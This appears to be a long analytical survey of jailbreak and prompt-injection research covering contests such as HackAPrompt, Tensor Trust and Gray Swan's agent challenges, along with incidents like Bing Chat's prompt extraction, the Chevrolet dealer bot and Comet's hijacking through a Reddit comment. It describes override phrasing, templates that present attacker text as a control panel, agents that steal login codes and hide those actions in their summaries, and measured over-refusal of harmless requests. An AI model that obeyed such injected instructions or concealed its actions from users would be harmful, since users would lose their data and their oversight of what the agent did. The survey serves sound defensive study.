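A judge who asks only whether the model answered will give credit for bad answers. Shen and colleagues used a prompt from their "Toxic" family to ask about unexplained joint pain, and they quote a reply in which the model swore at the user, recommended painkillers and suggested cutting off the arms. This reply arguably answers the question. Other exploits tell the model to make something up if it doesn't know, so the instruction that prevents a refusal also encourages a false answer.

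Counting offensive replies is no better as a measure. Google's Perspective classifier rated more than 22 per cent of the replies to "Toxic" prompts as toxic, but only 0.01 per cent of those to "Basic" prompts, the family that includes "Do Anything Now". This makes it more likely that "Do Anything Now" scored low in the WildChat logs largely because of the measure used.

Souly and colleagues released a stricter test, StrongREJECT, in 2024. Its automatic grader gives no marks for a refusal and otherwise scores an answer by how specific and convincing it is. Many jailbreaks with high reported success rates did much worse on this test. Souly and colleagues also tried jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and found that the jailbreaks themselves made its answers worse.

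A convincing answer can still be wrong, and few researchers can safely check a recipe for a weapon. Nikolić and colleagues found a way round this for The Jailbreak Tax, published in 2025. They made models refuse harmless subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and then jailbroke them. The "tax" is the share of the original model's accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

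Nikolić and colleagues measured the "jailbreak tax", the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. A model that solves 80 of 100 problems normally and 60 when jailbroken has a tax of 25 per cent. The largest tax they measured was 92 per cent, though other jailbreaks with similar success rates reduced accuracy much less.

This makes a success rate like 0.998 less alarming, but it matters more for a chemical procedure, which one wrong step can ruin, than for a phishing email, which only has to persuade its reader.

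### HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust

Contests can avoid this difficulty by setting a target that software can check. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a contest in which contestants had to make a model print a fixed boastful phrase or reveal a hidden key. Each of the ten challenges placed the contestant's text inside an operator's instructions, for example to translate whatever followed into Spanish. These were direct prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, since developers don't train models to refuse to print such a phrase.

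More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries competed for prizes worth $37,500. They could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google. The organisers had followed the best practice of the time and thought their instructions were robust, but contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody solved the last one, which allowed only emojis.

The contest had a playground for trying prompts and a separate page for submitting finished ones.

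| Where | Prompts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Submissions | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83.2% |

About 12 in 13 playground attempts failed, but contestants, like forum users, shared prompts that had already worked, so the submissions alone made the models look nearly defenceless. The playground rate shows how much work it takes to find an exploit, while the submission rate shows how well a copied one works. Both matter because a failed attempt takes seconds and a successful prompt can keep working for months.

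Success rates in the playground were nearly equal on the three models, at 7 to 8 per cent. Contestants chose their targets and adapted to them, so the similar rates don't show that the same prompts worked on all three. Some teams built tools to share prompts among themselves and test many at once.

HackAPrompt participants attacked fixed instructions, whereas players in *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) also wrote the defences. The online game simulates a bank, where each player protects an account with a secret access code and some text before and after the visitor's input. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads all of it and should print "access granted" only for the right code. An attacker who gets the model to print those words steals some of the account's money. If the attack fails, the defender earns a small reward.

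Players made 126,808 attacks, of which 69,906 were distinct, and wrote 46,457 defences. Some of the duplicates came from leading players, who reused the same attacks on weaker accounts until Toyer and colleagues restricted what those players could type, for instance by banning vowels.

Attacks also spread because players who had lost money could read the attack that took it and reuse the useful part in their own. In the first weeks most players simply asked for the code or for access. Many then adopted a role play in which the model was a talking door, and later a rare token that GPT-3.5 couldn't repeat and that often made it ignore the surrounding text. Toyer and colleagues call the spread "viral". It closely resembles that of "Do Anything Now", except that here the logs record who tried each attack and when.

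To see whether attacks worked beyond GPT-3.5, Toyer and colleagues paired them at random with good defences and tried the pairs on three models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2. They kept only pairs in which the attack succeeded on at least two of the three. After some manual checking, this left 775 attacks that overrode a defence and 569 that extracted its code. Many attacks therefore carry over to other models, but these counts can't be used to estimate what share do, because the researchers selected attacks that worked on more than one model. Some of the strategies also worked on real applications that had little in common with the game.

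### The 2025 contests against agents

In the contests that Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run since March 2025, attackers have to make an agent use simulated tools to do something its operator or user would object to, rather than just print a harmless phrase. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first contest, which offered $171,800 in prizes. In one scenario, a clerk's assistant had access to 100 patients' medical records, and the attacker had to obtain someone else's. In another, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun.

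Later in 2025, a smaller contest with $40,000 in prizes covered only indirect injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, made the task harder and more realistic by requiring, in nearly all the scenarios, that the agent's final reply to its user also hide what had happened. In one scenario, the attacker controls a marketing email and must get the agent to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

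| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the spring contest, participants broke every model on every kind of target behaviour. The organisers' own success rate for it is 12.7 per cent, not 3.4, because they divided by user sessions, and one session can hold many attempts. Their figures show how much depends on where the attacker's text comes from:

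| What the agent did wrong | Direct attack | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

"Direct attack" here includes jailbreaks and direct prompt injections. The last row also includes cases where the agent took on a forbidden objective, a category the contest tested only with direct attacks. Scenarios differed between the columns, so the comparison is inexact, but a nearly ninefold difference for prohibited actions is large. Safety training and system prompts concentrate on what a user might ask for, so an agent has less reason to distrust a log entry or an email that it fetched itself.

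Dziemian and colleagues found attack success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They warn against treating these as rates for real deployments. Attackers could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which an outsider usually wouldn't. But they got only one message and couldn't adapt to the agent's reply. Gray Swan's organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning on most of the models, to be fair to those without it.

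The ranking of developers also varies across studies. Claude models did best in both contests, but the two Claude 4 models did worst in *PrompTrend*. The studies used different model versions, attacks and scoring, so neither result is a general measure of a company's safety training.

### How successes accumulate

In the late-2025 contest, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so participants were not running out of exploits. A few models had sudden jumps in successes, some of which coincided with someone finding a template that worked in many scenarios.

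Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts on 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if participants spread them evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the probability of a scenario surviving 324 attempts would be 0.995³²⁴, or about 20 per cent, so roughly seven scenarios should have survived. Instead, 24 did. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but the more likely reason is that some scenarios were much harder than others. Applying the average success rate to every scenario therefore makes the model look easier to break than it was. More attempts on the 13 scenarios that were broken would have added successes without increasing the number of broken scenarios.

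Results from the spring contest suggest that attackers can find a working attack faster by starting from a collection of proven ones. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. A single attempt per target behaviour succeeded for between 20 and 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate approached 100 per cent on most models.

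Contests don't show how developers respond to attacks, because the targets stay largely the same for a few weeks. Participants also have permission, prizes and quick feedback. On a forum, the search for attacks is slower and less focused, and a developer who reads the posts can patch the chatbot while the search is still going on.

### Which attacks work on other models

People often share a prompt written for one chatbot and hope that it will work on others. Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer in this way by replaying 2,679 successful ones on the 13 contest models and two more. Success depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5, though they succeeded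 25 to 64 per cent of the time on the more vulnerable models.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same pattern for the spring contest. It also reports that models from the same developer tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks. A prompt that beats the best-defended chatbot is therefore the most useful one to post, because it probably works on many other chatbots, and on more of them than a prompt that beats a weakly defended one.

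These results are tentative because they cover only 44 attacks. Participants could also try one attack on several models and keep adapting it, which would make attacks look more transferable than they were when first written. Attacks didn't always work a second time, even on the original model.

*PrompTrend* reports less transfer between models. Only 16.9 per cent of its rewriting methods succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time on more than one family of models. Its discussion repeats this figure as the share of successful *prompts* that transfer, which is a different quantity. With success rates this low, a method can also fall just short of the 2 per cent threshold on one family. The contests' replays are better evidence because they tried the same successful texts on each model.

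Some attacks also worked with new payloads. In the spring contest, one template with a blank for the harmful task elicited 58 per cent of the target behaviours from Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent from Llama 3.3 70B. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attackers told the agent it was inside a simulation and presented their own text as the control panel.

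One participant had written all 63. Similarly, in Shen and colleagues' forum records, 28 persistent accounts supplied a disproportionate share of the jailbreaks. A crowd makes it more likely that somebody finds a template like this, but success may still depend on a few skilled people.

### The rounds of 2026

Gray Swan has turned the indirect-injection contest into a regular event. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), further rounds took place in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues had planned to use new scenarios and current models in each round, because a fixed set of attacks soon becomes a poor test of newer models. They also released the contest software, but published only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and none of which worked on any closed model. Developers receive the attacks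 on their own models, and the British and American government institutes receive all the attacks.

Reflection, an AI developer, is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bug bounty that Gray Swan runs against production agents, the software that customers use. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. This is a sponsor's description, but moving from simulated tools to production software would address one of the main doubts about the earlier contests, since real agents have filters, permissions and confirmation steps that a bare model in a contest lacks.

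## Incidents involving deployed chatbots

Gray Swan's contestants attacked agents in simulated settings, where the medical records they stole were fictional. A deployed chatbot serves real customers, and its operator can change it or switch it off within hours of an attack. Few operators publish their logs, so outsiders learn about most incidents from the press, and reporters often start from screenshots that users posted. Some well-known cases are much better documented than others.

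### Two bots that replied in public

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, with the manner of a good-natured young American woman. Within hours Tay was repeating others' racist and political remarks, and it later produced its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft deactivated the bot within 24 hours, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

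Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and a critical oversight by Microsoft, but didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to repeat a phrase after them, which Tay then added to its vocabulary.

If that is right, Tay doesn't closely fit any of the three kinds of attack. Making a bot repeat something only abuses a feature. Tay's learning made the abuse worse because it would have changed what Tay wrote to other people, whereas a jailbreak normally affects only the conversation in which someone uses it.

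Nobody disputes the shutdown or the tweets, which were public. The claim that users coordinated depends on Microsoft's account. The company could see the traffic, but it also had a reason to emphasize an attack more than its own design, though Lee did accept full responsibility. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a few people following a plan from many people copying a trick that works.

The attacks on the remoteli.io Twitter bot in September 2022 clearly spread by copying. The bot, run by a site that lists remote jobs, used GPT-3 to reply positively to tweets about remote work. On 15 September, days after Goodside publicised his translation trick, users began adding an order to their tweets telling the bot to disregard its instructions and do something else. Gizmodo reported that some got it to take responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. When somebody demanded a threat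 against the president, the bot followed both that instruction and its operator's by replying that "we" would overthrow him if he didn't support remote work. Willison recorded this exchange as his favourite.

These were direct prompt injections. The Decoder reported that one got the bot to reveal its instructions, which were to be positive about remote work and to write as "we". According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), the exploit went viral, hundreds of people tried it, and the bot shut down within about a day.

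The bot's replies helped the exploit spread because each one appeared under the tweet that had caused it, so anyone who saw a reply could also see how to repeat the exploit. The incident is also unusually well documented, because people could read the replies on the bot's own account without relying on screenshots.

### Bing Chat's hidden instructions

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told it to disregard its earlier instructions and write out the text at the start of the document. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) described the result, a list of rules for a chatbot codenamed Sydney. Under these rules, the chatbot had to give informative and logical answers, decline jokes that could hurt a group of people, and never disclose the name Sydney.

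This was a direct prompt injection because it broke the instruction to keep the codename secret. It caused very little harm. The list contained no customer data, although knowing the exact wording of a chatbot's rules may make them easier to get around.

On 14 February, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that Liu's list was genuine and described it as part of an evolving list of controls. Before that, it was possible that the model had invented the list, since a model can make up plausible instructions when a user asks for them. However, Marvin von Hagen, another student, had got the same list the previous Thursday by posing as a developer at OpenAI, and two differently worded requests are unlikely to produce the same invented text.

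By that Friday, Liu's original prompt had stopped working. He told Ars Technica that he would be surprised if Microsoft had done more than slightly adjust a filter. He then used another method to get the instructions again. This was a small example of a problem that Shen and colleagues later measured, in which a patch blocks one wording but not others.

### The Chevrolet dealer's chatbot

In late 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He noticed that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". To see how general the chatbot was, he asked it for a Python script, and it wrote one. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that White's screenshots got thousands of likes and reposts on Mastodon, that somebody copied them to X, where they went viral, and that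 more examples appeared on Reddit.

White's request was hardly an attack. He didn't tell the chatbot to ignore anything, and if its system prompt didn't forbid programming questions, he overrode nothing. Other users went further. According to Fast Company, one user, whom The Decoder names as Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with everything he said and then got it to accept one dollar for a $76,000 Chevrolet Tahoe. The Decoder also describes how Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and dictated the deal to offer. He got the price of a used car down from $18,633 to $17,300, with a resort weekend included. Both users' instructions were direct prompt injections, because they replaced the dealer's terms with the users' own.

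Business Insider noted that the one-dollar agreement wasn't legally binding. But operators can sometimes be held responsible for what their chatbots write. After Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That customer had believed the chatbot and bought full-price tickets as a result, whereas Bakke had dictated the chatbot's answer.

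Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, noticed the unusual traffic and quickly shut the bot down on that dealer's site. It also issued an update that identified and automatically banned users behind such traffic. In a statement printed in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath claimed that the chatbot had "thwarted every attempt" out of more than 3,000 that weekend.

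Fullpath's statement is hard to reconcile with the screenshots, unless the company meant only attempts to get at the dealer's data. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, did not dispute the funny screenshots when he spoke to Business Insider. He admitted that people who want silly tricks from a chatbot can get them, but said that far more attempts had failed and that people had kept trying for hours. Business Insider's reporter read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused.

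A total like the 3,000 attempts is rarely available, but Fullpath didn't publish how many succeeded, so the success rate can't be calculated. Ten successes would be a rate of 0.3 per cent and a hundred would be about 3 per cent, and either number would have supplied plenty of screenshots. Fullpath also didn't define an attempt, which could have been a single message or a whole conversation.

### Free answers from a shopping assistant

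People can use a company's chatbot for unrelated tasks, such as getting a car-shopping bot to write Python, instead of paying for a subscription. In April 2026, Fast Company described an apparent epidemic of people using customer-service bots this way. Its main example was Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, which gave users answers unrelated to shopping between late 2025 and early 2026.

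Reddit users reported that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, ran on Anthropic's Claude and that Amazon used a simple keyword filter to stop people from using the model for anything but shopping. They claimed to have got round the restrictions by out-arguing the bot or by telling it to leave out refusals. If Amazon set the restrictions, these were direct prompt injections, and Amazon paid the computing costs. Researchers at Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, reported that Rufus would answer almost any question.

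Rufus also gave more worrying answers, listing places to get dangerous chemicals and suggesting ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally. A prompt that got such answers from a model trained to refuse them would be a jailbreak, but Fast Company doesn't describe an exploit behind either one. Rufus listed the chemical sources just after refusing to help a customer find an ordinary item of clothing, which sounds more like a badly adjusted restriction than one that somebody had bypassed.

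The evidence on Rufus is weaker than on the Chevrolet chatbot because it includes no logs and no statement from Amazon. Fast Company doesn't explain how the Reddit users identified Claude, and a chatbot's own answer about which model it runs on would be unreliable. Users and security researchers reported much the same behaviour, so Rufus probably did answer general questions for some people, but it is unknown how many or for how long.

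The same article covers two claims that were probably false. In March 2026 a viral post appeared to show Pepper, the customer-service bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, writing software. A few weeks later, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that McDonald's support assistant was debugging Python and urged people to stop paying $20 a month for Claude. A news summary on X, written by the chatbot Grok, repeated the McDonald's claim as fact and gave it 1.6 million views and 30,000 likes.

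Chipotle's external communications manager, Sally Evans, called the post about Pepper "Photoshopped". She added that Pepper doesn't use generative AI and can't write code, which would make the exploit impossible. The McDonald's denial is weaker. It came from an unnamed source, who said an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots and videos online were believed to be fake.

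A company has an obvious reason to deny such a story, so the posts are better evidence than its denial. Fast Company found that the Instagram posts about McDonald's all used the same image as proof. If the trick had worked, some of the many people who saw the posts would surely have tried it with their own questions and posted the results. People did this with the Chevrolet chatbot within hours.

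### What a screenshot can establish

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chat in a minute or two by editing the image or by changing the text of the web page before capturing it. Genuine screenshots can also mislead. The Chevrolet chatbot agreed to the one-dollar sale after its user had ordered it to agree with everything, and a screenshot of only the last exchange would make it look as though the bot had offered the deal unprompted. A screenshot also doesn't show how many attempts came before it.

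If a shared prompt fails when someone else tries it, that is weak evidence that the original exploit was fake. The Autopian's *Chevy dealers AI chatbot allegedly recommended Fords, gave free access to ChatGPT* reports that its reporters tested Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the first posts, got only refusals, and so could not prove that the screenshots were authentic. Fullpath had changed the chatbot by then, so the reporters would have seen the same refusals whether the exploit was real or fake.

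A successful reproduction is much stronger evidence, particularly when somebody uses different wording, as von Hagen did with Bing Chat. Operators' logs are better still because they include failed attempts and the earlier part of each conversation. But operators choose which logs to release, and a reporter who sees only some of them can confirm that some attacks failed but can't tell how many worked.

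An image reposted ten thousand times is still one piece of evidence. The McDonald's claim, for example, spread widely without independent confirmation.

### Sexualised images of real women

In December 2025 WIRED reported that Reddit users were exchanging prompts and techniques for turning photographs of clothed women into images of them in bikinis, usually without the women's consent. The posts were on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the forums from which Shen and colleagues had collected prompts two years earlier. Mwende (2025) describes the investigation in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*.

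In one thread about Google's Gemini, a user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini. Another user replied with a generated image that showed her in one, so the first user didn't need an exploit or even a chatbot.

The evidence for this incident is stronger than for most because WIRED saw the exchange and ran its own tests. In those limited tests, basic English prompts were enough to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini images. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED reported them, and it banned the forum.

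Whether a basic prompt counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer had tried to prevent. A Google spokesperson said that the company's policies prohibit using its tools for sexually explicit content. OpenAI prohibits altering another person's likeness without consent, and said that it acts against users who make explicit deepfakes, including by banning accounts. But earlier in 2025 it had loosened some restrictions on images of adult bodies in nonsexual situations. If neither training nor a filter enforces a policy, a plain request may be enough to produce prohibited content without an exploit.

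Telegram users were trying to bypass the restrictions on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into X. Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media had spent a couple of years following a Telegram group whose members found ways round the restrictions on image generators. In early January 2026, sexualised images of real people, including minors, were flooding X after being made with Grok. Maiberg wrote then that some companies prevent this abuse better than others, and that he expected the problem with Grok to get much worse, judging by the exploits he had seen in the group.

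These exploits were jailbreaks, aimed at restrictions xAI had set. Maiberg's long observation of the group is good evidence that people trade such methods and use them mainly to abuse women. It doesn't show how many of the images on X required a jailbreak, since some users may have simply asked Grok for them. Grok's replies on X are public by default, but images and videos from its separate app and website are visible to others only if the user shares a link. WIRED reviewed about 1,200 such links and found sexual videos far more explicit than anything Grok made on X. Those links had been indexed by Google or posted on a deepfake pornography forum, so they aren't a representative sample of what people make in private.

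X responded on 3 January by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, which quotes both investigations, doubted that X's moderation was good enough to make the warning a serious threat. It also disagreed with Maiberg's description of such images as a "cost of doing business" for companies that offer image generators, arguing that design matters a great deal. An image generator that accepts any typed request gives people endless room to experiment, while a tool that only removes objects from photographs gives them very little.

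When someone jailbreaks an image generator, a usable image is itself the harm. Unlike a recipe for a weapon, it requires no further skill or materials from the person who asked for it. In early 2024 Willison could reasonably argue that the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, but that no longer holds for image generators.

### A Reddit comment that hijacked a browser

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, two employees of the browser maker Brave, demonstrated an indirect prompt injection against Comet, a Perplexity browser with an assistant that can read pages and act on them. *Agentic Browser Security* describes how an attacker can use a forum post to target someone who only wants a summary of the page.

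An attacker leaves a Reddit comment containing instructions for an assistant, and a user later asks Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise the thread. According to Brave's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's request. The model then followed the instructions in the comment. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* reports that the assistant fetched a one-time login code from the user's Gmail account and posted it in the comment box, where the attacker could read it.

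A one-time code shows a website that the person logging in controls a certain mailbox, so anyone who gets the code before it expires may be able to take over the account. Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another, but here the assistant accessed Gmail with the user's own access, so the Reddit page didn't have to. Comet had all three properties in Meta's rule of thumb for agents: it read untrusted text, could reach private data, and could send information out.

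Perplexity made several attempts at a fix, according to a timeline in Swipe Insight's *Perplexity Comet AI browser vulnerable to indirect prompt injection attack*:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave finds the flaw and reports it |
| 27 July | Perplexity makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 13 August | The flaw appears to be fixed |
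| 20 August | Brave publishes the attack, finds in later tests that the fix is still incomplete, and reports it again |

Brave was a competitor, as it was building similar abilities into its own assistant, Leo. But Perplexity's repeated changes are good evidence that the flaw was real. The attack was a demonstration, and it does not show that anyone had used the method against Comet's customers.

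Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025) described another flaw, in which an image contained instructions that a person couldn't see but that Comet's assistant picked up from a screenshot. Fellou, another AI browser, was vulnerable to instructions on a page that a user had only asked it to visit. An assistant that treats page text as commands can find them in a comment, an image or a whole website, so blocking one of these sources doesn't block the others.

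### False content without instructions

A comment can change an assistant's answer without giving it any instructions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested only false content in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). The added texts they print all promote things that don't exist, such as an invented restaurant that one sentence urges readers to choose for Mexican food near Austin. That sentence is grammatically an instruction, but it addresses diners rather than the software, so this is not a prompt injection as the term is used for Comet. The agent does what its user asked but repeats false information.

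A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches and writes a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, the three Cornell Tech researchers found that these searches kept returning the same few pages that anyone can write on, so running many searches protects the agent against a single bad source less than it might seem to. Sites such as Reddit and YouTube supplied 17 to 23 per cent of the addresses the agents retrieved, and more than half of those were on Reddit. One YouTube video came up for all 11 wordings of a question about vacuum cleaners. An attacker who adds text to such a page doesn't have to guess how anyone will phrase the question.

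The researchers used software to intercept the search results of three open-source agents and add about 13 words to the snippet under one frequently retrieved page for each topic. They posted nothing on the live web.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Runs whose report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
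| Share naming it, among runs that retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract describes the last row, 38 to 51 per cent, as the share of reports that cite the attacker's text, but the detailed results define it as the share that name the product once the agent has retrieved the page. Across all runs, the attack succeeded 22 to 37 per cent of the time.

A real attacker also can't choose which words a search engine puts in a snippet. Another test avoided this problem by adding about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. The agents named the product in 18 to 31 per cent of runs, even though the added text was at most 4 per cent of what they retrieved.

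When agents retrieved the altered page, they named a fictitious roadside-assistance company in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, but a fictitious cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent. In another test, which used 460 questions about medical supplements adapted from Reddit posts, a compound that doesn't exist appeared in 46 of the reports, or 10 per cent.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be harder to mislead. Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on commercial services without polluting the real web, so they only counted those services' citations. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1 per cent of its citations from sites that anyone can write on, compared with 0.4 per cent (three of 748) for OpenAI's service. OpenAI's service therefore looks much less exposed, although it may read pages that it doesn't cite.

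A detector that looks for hidden commands would find nothing in these comments. A filter for strange text would flag real users' comments more often than the added advertisements, which were slightly more fluent. Ignoring all user-written sites stops the attack. In a test on Co-STORM, this reduced an automatic quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubt that the score captures the value of first-hand advice.

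In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum on Reddit reported that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy were covertly posting there to influence chatbots' answers. One moderator described an example in a later 404 Media article, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A user had asked for advice about cholesterol, included screenshots from a dose-tracking app, and added a link to the app once the thread had attracted comments. The moderator believed that the app's makers were behind the post. Even if they were, the example is evidence of attempted manipulation and doesn't establish that any chatbot repeated the advertisement.

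### How common such incidents are

News reports can't answer this, because the number of reported incidents depends on two unknowns:

reported incidents = actual incidents × chance that an incident gets reported

Ten reports could mean 20 incidents of which the press covered half, or 10,000 of which it covered one in a thousand.

Some kinds of attack are also much more likely to be reported than others. People who get a chatbot to offer them a car for a dollar want to share the result, while people who get a convincing phishing email from one keep it quiet, and the email's recipients can't tell that a chatbot wrote it. The victim of an indirect injection may not notice anything, particularly if the assistant's summary leaves out what it did. News reports therefore greatly overrepresent pranks, and an absence of reported thefts through browser assistants is only weak evidence that there have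 been none.

The amount of coverage doesn't show how large or harmful an incident was either. The AI Incident Database lists 28 reports about Tay, eight about the Chevrolet chatbot, four about remoteli.io and one about the extraction of Bing Chat's instructions. Tay's higher count may only mean that the database collected more of the articles about it.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Reporters wrote about the first hijacked chatbots because they were new, but a similar prank on a small company's chatbot today might not interest them. A fall in coverage could therefore come from better defences or from reporters losing interest. A rise could come from more attacks, more chatbots, or a fake that many people believed.

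Horwitz estimated that several hundred dealers used Fullpath's chatbots, and one of them made the news. The number of chatbots at risk is of little use without their logs, because the others may have resisted the same prompts, or nobody may have tried them.

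## Trials of patches and filters

Fullpath ended the one-dollar Chevrolet offers by switching off the dealer's chatbot, which stops every exploit but also ends the service. A patch has to stop the exploit while the chatbot keeps serving everyone else, so researchers who test patches measure two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that a patch misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks.

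### Where a developer can patch

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model, including training it to refuse, running classifiers alongside it, searching for abuse afterward, and setting stricter limits for accounts that look risky. A company can also edit the system prompt. An operator that rents its model can't retrain it but can usually use the other measures.

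| Where | Speed | Main cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Often months | Training and retesting a very large model | The model may refuse more harmless requests |
| Filter | Days to weeks | Retraining a small model, and running it on every message | It blocks some harmless prompts and can delay answers |
| System prompt | Minutes | Very little | Users may override it, and a broad rule can block legitimate uses |
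| User accounts | Minutes, once somebody has identified the account | Staff to review cases and appeals | Innocent users can lose access, and the exploit still works for everyone else |

Piet and colleagues note that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months or more behind the newest jailbreaks. A developer can replace a filter without changing the main model.

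More safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for questions about biology, with the production filters switched off:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to the most dangerous questions | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

This trade-off can be avoided. OpenAI reports that, on a broader set of subjects, Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones.

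A system prompt is the easiest thing to change, but HackAPrompt's contestants got past nine of ten sets of instructions that the organisers had thought robust. Newer models follow the operator's instructions more reliably. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections in its automated tests, but the attacks came from the same automated approach that OpenAI uses to train the model, so they are weaker evidence of how it would handle a new attack devised by a person.

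Account limits have the advantage that most users never notice them. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk. But the company warns that Astra's extra checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Blocking a wording and fixing a bug

Suppose a shop's website accepts negative quantities, so that a customer who orders minus one coat gets a refund. A programmer adds a line of code that rejects any quantity below one. Every order passes through that line, so it also blocks every other negative quantity, including those nobody has tried. Another programmer can confirm this by reading the code.

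A role-play jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line of code. It works because of what the model learned from its training text, which also lets the model write a play or imitate a pirate. The developer can train the model or a filter on examples of the jailbreak and hope that it learns to recognise similar ones, but nobody can inspect the trained model or filter to find out which other wordings it covers.

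If a prompt contains 20 phrases and each has two acceptable substitutes, the prompt can be worded in 3²⁰ ways, or about 3.5 billion. A decent classifier will recognise most of these versions, but an attacker needs only one that the patch misses and the model still follows. Shen and colleagues quickly found such versions when they tested reworded prompts on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

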